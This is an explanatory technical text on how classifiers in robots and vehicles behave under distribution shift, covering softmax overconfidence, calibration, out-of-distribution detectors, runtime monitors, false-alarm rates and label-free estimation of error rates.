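A robot that drifts towards the kerb can still stop in time if it detects that its camera images no longer resemble the ones its developers tested. It can't count its errors without labels, but most classifiers output a confidence with each answer, and checking it costs almost nothing. The last layer produces a number for each class, called a logit and written z_k, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

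p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The class with the highest p_k is the network's answer, and that p_k is its confidence. If confidence reliably fell whenever fog or a new site made the network less accurate, the robot could slow down or call a person.

### Confidence far from the training data

With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference d between the two logits, and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 10 gives 99.995%. The formula does not measure how similar the input is to the training data.

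Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that d can become as large as one likes in a ReLU network. The bends in such a network's function divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx lie on a straight line away from the origin. This line can't return to a region it has left, and there are only finitely many, so it must eventually stay in one. There, the difference between the logits of classes 1 and 2 is

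d(α) = α (v₁ − v₂)·x + (a₁ − a₂),

where the weights v and the constants a no longer change. The difference therefore grows in proportion to α. If (v₁ − v₂)·x is 0.5 and the constants are equal, α = 2 gives a confidence of 73% and α = 20 gives 99.995%. As α increases further, the confidence approaches 100%.

The same argument works for any number of classes and for almost every direction. It requires only that no two classes have the same weights v in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the logits by 10 afterwards would not help, since α would only have to be ten times larger. Not every kind of classifier has this problem. The paper also proves that a radial basis function network, whose outputs fade with distance from stored examples, assigns nearly equal confidence to all classes far from the data.

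Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of random noise and found the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence for each. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the enlarged pixel values were outside the allowed range, but after the researchers clipped them to fit, each of four networks still gave confidence above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images.

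Hein and colleagues chose α to produce high confidence, so they showed that such images are easy to construct, not that a robot will often meet them. Their result therefore does not necessarily contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that classifiers became less confident as images became noisier. Hein and colleagues' results on unmodified images are a better guide to confidence in use. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 82.5% on noise and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers. Confidence fell by only about 15 points on house numbers, even though every answer was wrong because none of the network's ten classes is a number.

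### Calibration under shift

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with how often the network is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose half of the answers have a confidence of 95% and are right 93% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 70% and are right 60% of the time. The calibration error is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 points.

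A common remedy is temperature scaling, in which developers divide all the logits by a number T that they choose on held-out data. With T = 2, a logit difference of 4 gives a confidence of 88% instead of 98%. The network's answers do not change. But the held-out data comes from P, so T is only known to be right for P.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on 80 distorted versions of the ImageNet test set, taken from ImageNet-C. The methods included a plain ResNet-50, temperature scaling, dropout (averaging over many runs in which random units are switched off) and an ensemble (averaging the outputs of ten networks that started from different random weights).

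| Method | Median calibration error | Exceeded in a quarter of the distorted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Dropout | 4.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Every method's calibration worsened as the shift increased, and good calibration on the ordinary test did not usually carry over to shifted data. On ad-click data in which the researchers replaced some input values with random ones, temperature scaling was worse than no correction, with a median error of 11.3 points compared with 9.7.

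Ensembles probably do well on distorted images because their members disagree about them. D'Amour and colleagues found similar disagreement on unfamiliar photographs among networks trained with different random seeds. If six of ten networks choose one class and four choose the other, each with 95% confidence, the average confidence is only 59%. An ensemble won't help if all its members rely on the same shortcut, because they will all make the same mistake. Running an ensemble also multiplies the computation for each frame, although Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit with five networks.

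In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that calibration declined more slowly under shift in two newer designs that don't use convolution. They think the loss of accuracy in these designs is now likely to matter more in practice than the loss of calibration. The designs with the best calibration on ordinary ImageNet also had the best calibration on shifted images. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of getting better confidence estimates from the same design, while Minderer and colleagues compared different designs.

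Much of this evidence comes from artificial distortions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and wildlife cameras. Networks that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of pretrained networks did best. Minderer and colleagues had found that about 200 times more pretraining images made no consistent difference to calibration, but all the networks they compared had some pretraining. Perhaps some pretraining improves calibration and more adds little.

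Roschewitz and colleagues also found that a single network's calibration under shift improved when they added a few pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used for temperature scaling and similar corrections. Methods designed specifically for shift did not necessarily do better than this simple change. However, changes that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, so a developer who chooses a method by its calibration on P may reject the one that would work best in operation.

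A well-calibrated network can still make many errors. If fog lowers both its accuracy and its average confidence from 76% to 40%, the network is still well calibrated, and the drop in confidence gives the robot a usable warning. Average confidence would then also estimate overall accuracy without labels. But calibration doesn't guarantee a useful warning. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a classifier that predicts the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence never changes, so it can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

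### Scores and thresholds

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest version uses the network's confidence as the score, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes how a threshold on confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Developers might set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of their test images. The detector then wrongly flags 5% of inputs from P, but that setting doesn't determine how many unfamiliar images it will catch.

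For Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a confidence threshold that passed 95% of its own test images also passed 78.3% of the house numbers. They then retrained the network to have low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to make it as confident as possible. This cut the share of house numbers that passed to 11.8% without increasing the error rate on ordinary images. But the share that passed from CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs of other kinds of object, barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%. The CIFAR-100 result is more relevant to a pavement robot, which is more likely to meet an unfamiliar vehicle in an ordinary street than an image of pure noise.

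Other detectors use more than the confidence. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) lists several, including the energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is based on log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is close to the largest logit when that logit is well above the others. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 99.99%, and so do logits of 2, −8 and −8, because the differences are the same. The energy formula gives about 10 for the first set and 2 for the second. A detector that uses energy can therefore flag inputs that produce unusually small logits, even when the confidence is high.

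Lee and colleagues' detector of 2018 uses the features inside the network instead. It calculates the average feature values μ for each class in the training data and the matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input with features φ is

D² = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ).

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An input that is 2 above average on both has a distance of 2.1. An input that is 2 above average on one and 2 below on the other has a distance of 8.9, even though each of its values is as common on its own as those of the first input. The detector can flag an unfamiliar combination of familiar features, as long as the network's features represent whatever is unusual about the input.

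### Other runtime monitors

Out-of-distribution detectors are one kind of runtime monitor. In a 2021 survey, Rahman and colleagues divided monitors for robots into those that learn from past experience, those that look for inconsistencies and those that use uncertainty or confidence (as described in Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*).

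Developers can build a monitor by training a second network on examples of the main network's past successes and failures. It might learn that the main network tends to miss pedestrians against a low sun. It has no examples of failures in conditions the robot has never encountered, so its performance may drop there too.

One kind of monitor compares outputs that should agree. If a detector finds a pedestrian in the first and third of three consecutive frames but not the second, it probably missed the pedestrian in the second. Similarly, a camera and a laser scanner should find the same obstacle in the same place. A monitor published by Klingner and colleagues in 2022 checks whether the edges in a street image match those in the network's depth map and in its division of the scene into road, cars and so on. These checks don't need labels or a definition of an unusual image, but they miss consistent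 errors. If a detector overlooks a pedestrian in every foggy frame, comparing its outputs across those frames won't reveal the error.

Monitors that use uncertainty rely on the methods already described, such as ensembles and dropout, and have the same calibration problems under shift.

Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate 16 monitors published between 2019 and 2024. Some are close to what a car would need. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor predicts when a laser-based detector has missed an object, and works better using the detector's early layers than its last one. Wu and colleagues' monitor, which flags unfamiliar objects in street scenes, performed well with little extra computing. But six of the 16 had handwritten digits among their test data, so there is less evidence for robots and vehicles than one would expect from 16 methods. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single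 monitor covers all the risks. Monitors that examine inputs catch obvious anomalies but are worse at detecting subtler ones such as rare environmental conditions, those that examine the inside of the network often need a lot of computing, and those that examine outputs are prone to overconfidence.

### False alarms

Suppose that a network fails on 1% of frames, and that a monitor flags 95% of the failures and 5% of the good frames. In 10,000 frames there are 100 failures, of which the monitor flags 95, and 9,900 good frames, of which it flags 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or 16%. In general, if f is the share of frames that fail, s the share of failures the monitor flags and u the share of good frames it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

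f s / (f s + (1 − f) u).

At ten frames per second, this monitor raises about 30 false alarms a minute. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of good frames. As the network improves, a smaller share of the alarms is real. The share is 74% if the network fails on 12.8% of frames, like the earlier detector that worked mostly at night, but only 2% if it fails on 0.1% of frames.

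The same monitor looks much better when judged by the frames it accepts. Only five of those 9,410 frames are failures, an error rate of 0.05% instead of 1%. Whether that reduction justifies 495 false alarms depends on how the robot responds to them. A delivery robot could slow down slightly at each one and lose little time, but a car that brakes hard at each one creates a new danger.

A monitor can also reject so much that the system does little useful work. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied systems that act only on answers with a high enough reliability score. One of their networks classified pictures of skin lesions with 86% accuracy. Using a limited set of labelled pictures, the researchers could certify that at least 80% of the accepted answers were right while accepting essentially every picture. To certify 90%, they had to reject about half of the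 pictures on average, even though all the data came from the same source.

Certification requires more labelled examples when developers want a separate guarantee for each condition, such as day, night and fog. Priye and colleagues calculate that a single group needs 179 accepted and labelled examples for an 80% chance of certification if the true error rate among accepted answers is 5% and the limit is 10%. With fifty groups, each needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407 because the rate is so close to the limit.

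The monitor's 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate are also test results, measured on data the developers have, so they can change at runtime too. Wet roads might make the monitor flag 30% of good frames, or new kinds of failure might reduce its detection rate to 60%. If both happened and the network still failed on 1% of frames, only 2% of alarms would be real and the monitor would miss 40 of every 100 failures.

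### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution detector looks for unfamiliar inputs, but the robot needs a monitor that detects wrong outputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch the network's errors. In one of their examples, brightening the test images reduced accuracy by about 13%, but the network was still right on more than 80% of them, so a detector that rejected all the brightened images would throw away mostly correct answers. A network can also be wrong on images that closely resemble its training data, and an out-of-distribution detector is designed to let those through.

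To measure how much this matters, they simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every image from outside the original source and accepted every image from inside it. They tested it in 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks. The unfamiliar images showed new classes, were distorted, or were deliberately altered to mislead the network. Even with new classes, where the network can't be right, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in the median scenario. It missed more with distorted and deliberately altered images.

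This figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of an unfamiliar class. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 unfamiliar ones, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors may occur on familiar ones, which even a perfect detector would not flag.

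The detector that moved to night work is an extreme case. Its error rate more than quadrupled, but a perfect out-of-distribution check would flag none of the images, because the training data already included night scenes.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the task was to catch the network's errors or to recognise unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside the ranges seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who picked a monitor from a published comparison of out-of-distribution detectors might therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. Leaving out the training images that the network itself had misclassified raised the share of errors Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while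 the share of its alarms that were real stayed at 68%.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also useful, because developers can only measure how well a monitor catches errors in conditions for which they have labelled examples. They have no examples of failure in a condition they never thought of, so the input's unfamiliarity may be the only warning. Even a correct answer in such a condition may be luck, and an operator who has promised to stay within tested conditions has reason to stop anyway. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of error detection, and note that most existing detectors can serve this purpose without modification.

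Judging by Schotschneider and colleagues' table, researchers still focus mostly on detecting unfamiliar inputs rather than the network's errors. Ten of the 16 monitors check for unfamiliar inputs or new classes, and only three check for errors, including one that checks for both.

### Alarms on a stream of frames

A robot receives a stream of images, so a monitor can wait for several flags before it raises an alarm. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of good frames, independently of one another, and raises an alarm when at least five of the last ten frames are flagged. If all ten frames are good, the probability of an alarm is about 1 in 16,000. At ten frames per second, the alarm would be on for about two good frames an hour, compared with 1,800 if every flag raised an alarm. However, the alarm comes at least half a second after the failures begin, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres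 in that time.

The improvement depends on false flags being independent, but they tend to cluster, as missed pedestrians do. A puddle that stays in view for two seconds can cause 20 false flags in a row and set off the alarm anyway.

Small, lasting changes take much longer to detect. If the share of flagged frames rises from 5% to 7%, a monitor can compare the average over n frames with the usual 5%. Chance makes this average vary with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95/n). To keep false alarms rare, developers might require a rise of three standard deviations. For a rise of two points to reach that level,

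n = 9 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,070 frames,

and even then the monitor has only about an even chance of raising the alarm. Halving the rise to one point makes n four times as large. If the scene changes so slowly that only one frame every five seconds counts as independent, collecting 1,070 of them takes an hour and a half.

A monitor could give a system more time to react by predicting trouble. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, built one for robots that steer directly from camera images. It compresses recent images, predicts how they will continue, and estimates the probability that the robot will still be safe some frames later, for example that a racing car will still be on the track. They tested it on two simulated tasks and on small physical racing cars. Over long periods, forecasting the images and then judging them worked better than predicting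 safety in one step.

But this monitor is also subject to distribution shift. Errors in its predicted images build up, so the network that judges them receives images less and less like those it was trained on. Mao and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting this network during operation, without labels, so that its outputs became more decisive. They report that it stayed accurate under shift. However, without labels to check against, the adjustment could in principle also reinforce a wrong judgement. The tests also used small racing cars on a track, which makes them weak evidence about city traffic.

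None of these monitors can detect a concept shift, like the one with the yellow warehouse tape, because only labels reveal it. Priye and colleagues simulated one in a text classifier that sorts requests by what the user wants. They turned some of its correct, high-confidence answers into errors without changing the requests. Their monitor received labels for 5% of the requests and checked for changes at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift, which probably means it raised the alarm in about one run in nine. They conclude that such monitoring reacts too slowly to protect the requests the system has already handled.

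The percentage can't be applied to a robot, because it depends on the size of the shift and on how quickly labels arrive, but the same calculation works wherever labels are rare. If a robot's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5% and people check one answer in twenty, it takes about 680 labels, or nearly 14,000 answers, for the rise to reach three standard deviations. By then the robot has made about 340 extra errors.

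The text classifier had difficulty recovering from a shift as well as detecting it. With a 5% shift, Priye and colleagues could use new labels to restore the accuracy of accepted answers to 91.3%, but the system then accepted only about half of the requests. With a 10% shift, it could not certify any answers and rejected them all.

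## Can performance on runtime data be estimated without labelling it?

A runtime monitor checks one frame or a short run of frames. An operator deciding whether a fleet of robots may keep working needs e_Q, the current error rate over everything the robots see. People could label a random sample of recent images and count the errors, but that costs money, and for some tasks the correct answer only becomes known weeks later. Label-free methods estimate e_Q from the network, its labelled test data and many unlabelled runtime images.

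### Reweighting the test results

Importance weighting uses the labelled test images a second time, but counts each one more or less heavily depending on how common such images have become. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an image x under P and Q, its weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The estimate from n test images is

ê_Q = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) · 1[f(x_i) ≠ y_i],

where the last factor is 1 if the network f gets image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right.

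For the detector whose share of night images rose from 5% to 60%, each night image in the test set has a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12 and each day image a weight of 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42. The detector made 190 errors on day images and 100 on night images in the 10,000-image test set. The weighted count is 190 × 0.42 + 100 × 12 ≈ 1,280, which gives the 12.8% error rate calculated earlier. Because each night error counts as twelve, ten more or fewer by chance would move the estimate by 1.2 percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted test set is about as informative as 1,360 equally weighted images.

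A second classifier can estimate the ratio between p(x) and q(x) for camera images, even though nobody can write down either one. Developers mix equal numbers of test and runtime images and train the classifier to separate them. If it gives an image a probability g of coming from runtime, the image's weight is g/(1 − g). In the example, 12 of every 13 night images in the mixture come from runtime, so g should be 12/13 for a night image, which again gives a weight of 12.

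Large weights make the estimate unstable, so developers often cap them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap of 5 for business data. The same cap would make the estimate for the detector steadier but lower it to about 8.9% (after rescaling the weights to average 1). Weights can also be too small if the second classifier separates the two sources too well. For example, if it recognises a new site with certainty from the colour of the floor, every test image gets a weight near zero, even if the floor has no effect on the network's errors.

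Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) avoid estimating the full ratio in *Entropic Projection Alignment*. They divide each feature into ten ranges and look for the smallest change to the weights that makes the share of test data in each range match the runtime data. They do the same for the model's predictions. They report estimates 30–70% better than those of earlier methods. They designed the method for tables with meaningful columns rather than images.

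Importance weighting relies on two assumptions. The first is that every runtime condition appears in the test data. If fog doesn't, the formula has no images of fog to weight, so the estimate leaves fog out. The second is that the correct answer for a given input is the same at runtime as in the test data, because the weights change how much each test example counts but not its label.

The formula also treats the labelled examples as a fair sample of P, which they often aren't. In a hospital, for example, the result of a blood test exists only for patients whose doctors ordered one. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for covariate shift together by using the weight

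w(x) = q(x)/p(x) · 1/π(x),

where π(x) is the probability that an example like x received a label.

Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. At the first hospital, half the patients are older, and doctors test 80% of the younger patients but only 20% of the older ones. The error rate among tested patients is 14%. At a second hospital, 80% of patients are older, so the true error rate is 26%. Correcting only for the difference in age gives an estimate of 20%, and so does correcting only for who was tested. Correcting for both gives each tested older patient a weight of (0.8/0.5)/0.2 = 8 and each tested younger patient a weight of (0.2/0.5)/0.8 = 0.5, and the estimate is then 26%.

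Ulichney and Coston combine these weights with a model of the expected loss for each patient. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the two parts, so it is small if both errors are moderate. They tested the method on intensive-care records with real patient data but simulated outcomes, so they knew the true error rate. Their estimate had the least bias at three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the first hospital. But a method with only one of the two corrections had about the same typical total error at two of the three, and the results at the other were too uncertain to rank the methods.

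All the methods compared became biased when labelling depended on an unrecorded factor that also affected the outcome. A robot operator could cause the same problem by labelling only clips in which a safety driver intervened. The driver may have reacted to something the camera did not show, and errors the driver missed would never be labelled.

### Identical inputs with different answers

Any method that estimates performance without labels must assume something about the correct answers. For example, the two warehouses where yellow tape has opposite meanings could produce camera images with exactly the same distribution, with tape in 20% of them. Suppose the network labels every taped area as forbidden, as in the test data, and is right about everything else. Its error rate would be 0% in the first warehouse, where tape marks forbidden areas, and 20% in the second, where it marks a permitted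 route.

An estimator receives the same test data, unlabelled images and network outputs in both warehouses, so it must return the same estimate. An estimate of 0% is 20 points too low in the second warehouse. An estimate of 10% is off by 10 points in both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. More images would not help, because they would also be the same in both warehouses.

A similar ambiguity arises in practice when two causes have the same effect on the data. Leest and colleagues study a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will not renew their subscriptions. If recorded listening falls, customers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a program that combines two tables may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to leave than before.

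The researchers simulated both causes and compared two estimators. Importance weighting assumes that the customers themselves have changed. Optimal transport, in the version they tested, pairs new records with labelled old ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then reuses the old labels. This makes sense if only the way the data is recorded has changed. The table shows the average error in estimating the F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of predicted departures that were real with the share of real departures that the model predicted.

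| What changed | Keeping the old score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but did worse than keeping the old score when the assumption was false. When both causes were present, keeping the old score worked better than either method.

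Leest and colleagues' method reproduces both changes on the labelled old data. If customers' ages are now missing from 60% of records, for example, it removes the ages from a similar share of the old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights the old records using only the columns that the fault does not affect. On twelve public datasets with artificially missing values, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for ordinary importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming the accuracy had not changed.

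The method requires engineers to know which faults are present. When the researchers added four faults at once, the average error increased with the number of faults they left out of the calculation. In a twelve-week example, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the share of customers leaving almost doubled. The fall occurred even without the artificial faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

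Robots have the same problem, because dusk and a dirty lens can darken a picture in similar ways. An engineer could use the time of day or a record of lens cleaning to tell them apart. If the lens is the cause, the engineer can darken the labelled test images in the same way and measure the new error rate.

### A limit for the worst case

Another approach is to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known limit in 2010. For any classifier h from a family H, such as all the functions that a network of a given design can compute,

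e_Q(h) ≤ e_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The first term on the right is the error rate under P, which the test score estimates. The second term, ½ d(P, Q), is the largest difference between P and Q in how often any two classifiers in the family disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of the two error rates, e_P + e_Q, that a single classifier in the family can achieve.

To see why the limit holds, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong under Q, either h disagrees with h* or h* is wrong too. The rate at which h and h* disagree under Q is at most ½ d higher than under P. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most e_P(h) + e_P(h*). Adding these terms gives the formula.

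The limit can be far above the true error rate, as it is for the night detector. A flexible family contains two classifiers that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image. They disagree on 5% of images under P and 60% under Q, so the middle term is 55 points. If the best single network has error rates of 1% under P and 4% under Q, λ is 5 points. The limit is then 2.9 + 55 + 5 = 62.9%, while the true error rate is 12.8%. The middle term is large because it allows for the worst pair of classifiers in the family, although the operator cares about only one network.

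For images from two different sites, the limit may be useless. A family of classifiers flexible enough to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, as Zech and colleagues' network did, probably also contains two classifiers that agree at one hospital and disagree at the other. The middle term would then be close to 100 points, which makes the limit uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. The 2010 theorem also adds a margin for estimating d from limited data, and this margin grows with the flexibility of the family.

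The limit does not remove the need for an assumption either. For the two warehouses, the first two terms are zero, because the network makes no errors in the first warehouse and the images have the same distribution in both. But any classifier must be wrong about the tape in one of them, so λ is 20 points. The limit is therefore exactly right, but calculating it requires labels from the second warehouse.

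Amoukou and colleagues use a general form of this limit to decide which statistics to match when reweighting. Matching averages may not be enough. Suppose half the reweighted test values are −1 and half are +1, while half the runtime values are −2 and half are +2. Both averages are zero, but the rules "above −1.5" and "above 1.5" disagree on all the test values and none of the runtime values, so the middle term is 100 points, its maximum.

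### Estimates based on confidence

Average confidence estimates accuracy well only while the network stays well calibrated, which it often doesn't under shift. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead uses the known number of errors in held-out data to set a threshold on confidence.

Developers can estimate the error rate on unlabelled runtime data from the network's confidence or a similar score. They choose a threshold so that the share of labelled, held-out images below it equals the measured error rate on those images. The share of runtime images below the same threshold is the estimated runtime error rate. For example, suppose a network gets 290 of 10,000 held-out images wrong, and developers set the threshold at 0.62 because exactly 290 of those images have a confidence below it. If 1,100 of 10,000 runtime images have a confidence below 0.62,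 the estimated error rate is 11%.

The method assumes only that the number of images below the threshold stays close to the number of errors, so the 290 low-confidence images need not be the ones the network got wrong. The method still works for a network that is always somewhat overconfident, because the threshold will be higher. But the assumption fails for the warehouse network that identifies forklifts by the grey floor. At the all-grey site, that network is as confident as before, so the estimate would stay near 2% while the true error rate is 50%.

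*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports large errors of this kind in radar data. A radar on the Chinese coast made 71 recordings of buoys and passing ships, each about a minute long, over three days as the sea changed from smooth to rough. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. They averaged the estimation errors so that each range of true error rates counted equally. Otherwise, the many recordings on which a detector still worked well could have hidden poor estimates for the rest.

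| Method | Estimation error, two classes | Estimation error, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 points | 31.8 points |
| Zang and colleagues' method | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| The same with a threshold | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

The confidence-based methods mostly underestimated the error rate, and they did worst when the detector was failing badly. Zang and colleagues' method also assumes that the classes are as common at runtime as in the training data. If half of all objects are people but the network labels only a fifth of all objects as people, at least 30% of its labels must be wrong, however confident it is.

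The method applies this idea by assigning labels to the network's outputs in the same proportions as in the training data, so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Suppose that every output at the grey warehouse is 98% forklift and 2% person, and that people and forklifts were equally common in training. Half of the outputs then get the label "forklift", with a mismatch of 0.02, and the other half get "person", with a mismatch of 0.98. The average mismatch, 0.50, is the estimated error rate, and it equals the true one. In the version with a threshold, developers choose a cut-off on held-out data, and the estimate is the share of mismatches that reach it.

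But if only 10% of the objects at the grey site are people, the network is wrong on only 10% of the objects and the estimate is still 50%. The method can also overestimate performance. If the network mistakes people for forklifts as often as forklifts for people, its answers have the expected proportions, and the estimate is no better than average confidence. The assumption of constant proportions probably held for the radar, which watched the same stretch of sea throughout. It would not hold for a robot that moves from a business park to a street with a school.

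Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address another problem with confidence: it can be too high for common classes and too low for rare ones. Suppose a network labels 95% of skin images as harmless, with 99% confidence and 96% accuracy, and the rest as cancer, with 50% confidence and 70% accuracy. Its average confidence is 1.85 percentage points above its accuracy, and a simple correction subtracts that difference from later averages. If the network labels half of a new clinic's images as harmless and half as cancer, with the same confidence and accuracy for each class as before, the corrected estimate is 72.7%, but the true accuracy is 83%. Correcting each class separately would give the right figure.

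Li and colleagues applied such class-by-class corrections to several estimators and tested them on three classification tasks. Two used small photographs with artificial distortions, and the third used skin images from seven other collections. The corrections reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.5 to 2.9 points for the best single method, which rescales the confidence before setting a threshold. Estimates of sensitivity, the share of true cases that the network finds, were much worse, with the average error across the methods falling from 20.4 to 15.0 points. A hospital that mainly wants to know how many cancers the network misses would therefore get a less reliable estimate than the accuracy results suggest.

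The corrections assume that the relation between confidence and correctness stays the same within each predicted class. Changes in class frequency can also break this assumption. When Li and colleagues tested one of their networks only on the two classes that were rarest in training, the corrections reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which was still large. The network's predictions of the other eight classes were now always wrong, although they had often been right on the original data.

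### Agreement between networks

Recht and colleagues found that networks' scores on the rebuilt ImageNet test lay close to a straight line when plotted against their original scores. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported similar lines for many other pairs of datasets, a pattern they called accuracy on the line. The relation is clearest after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy A into the number z for which a standard normal variable is below z with probability A. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is then

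z(accuracy under Q) = a · z(accuracy under P) + b.

An operator who knew a and b could predict runtime accuracy from the test score alone. Finding them directly would require labels from Q, but Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 that when the accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other usually lie on a line with almost the same a and b. The operator can therefore estimate a and b from agreement rates, which can be measured without labels.

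Suppose one pair of networks gives the same answer for 84.1% of test images and 50% of runtime images. For another pair, the figures are 97.7% and 84.1%. The transformed values fall from 1 to 0 for the first pair and from 2 to 1 for the second, so a = 1 and b = −1. A network with a test accuracy of 93.3% (z = 1.5) should then have a runtime accuracy of 69.1% (z = 0.5). In practice, developers would fit the line to many pairs.

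A linear relation between test scores and scores on shifted data is not guaranteed. Miller and colleagues themselves found weak relations for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from a new hospital. In 2022, Teney and colleagues described real datasets on which networks with higher test scores did worse after a shift. Zech and colleagues' five pneumonia networks showed much the same pattern. A single line also can't fit both CLIP and ResNet-101, which scored equally on ImageNet but very differently on ObjectNet.

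Agreement between networks, like an ensemble, does not help when the networks share a shortcut. Two networks that both rely on the warehouse floor agree as often at the new site as at the old one, even though their accuracy falls. Zang and colleagues make the same objection to estimating a radar detector's error rate from its disagreements with a second detector that has the same design and was trained on the same data.

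### Two methods for safety-critical systems

An operator may not be allowed to store camera images from public streets, or may lack the capacity to send them all to a server. In *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023) propose a method that needs only histograms of the values that selected neurons take during operation. Developers then remove images from the test set until the remaining ones produce similar histograms, and recompute the test score on those.

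For each selected neuron i, they divide the possible values into ranges, or bins, numbered j. They require

|share of runtime images in bin (i, j) − share of remaining test images in bin (i, j)| ≤ ε

for every neuron and every bin, and look for the smallest number of test images to remove. Removing an image may bring one neuron's histogram closer and push another's further away, so a solver has to consider all the neurons together.

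To make night images 60% of the night detector's test set, the developers would have to keep all 500 of them and only 333 of the 9,500 day images. Cutting the set to 833 images would widen Hoeffding's margin from 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. Importance weighting uses the same information but keeps every image and changes only how much each one counts.

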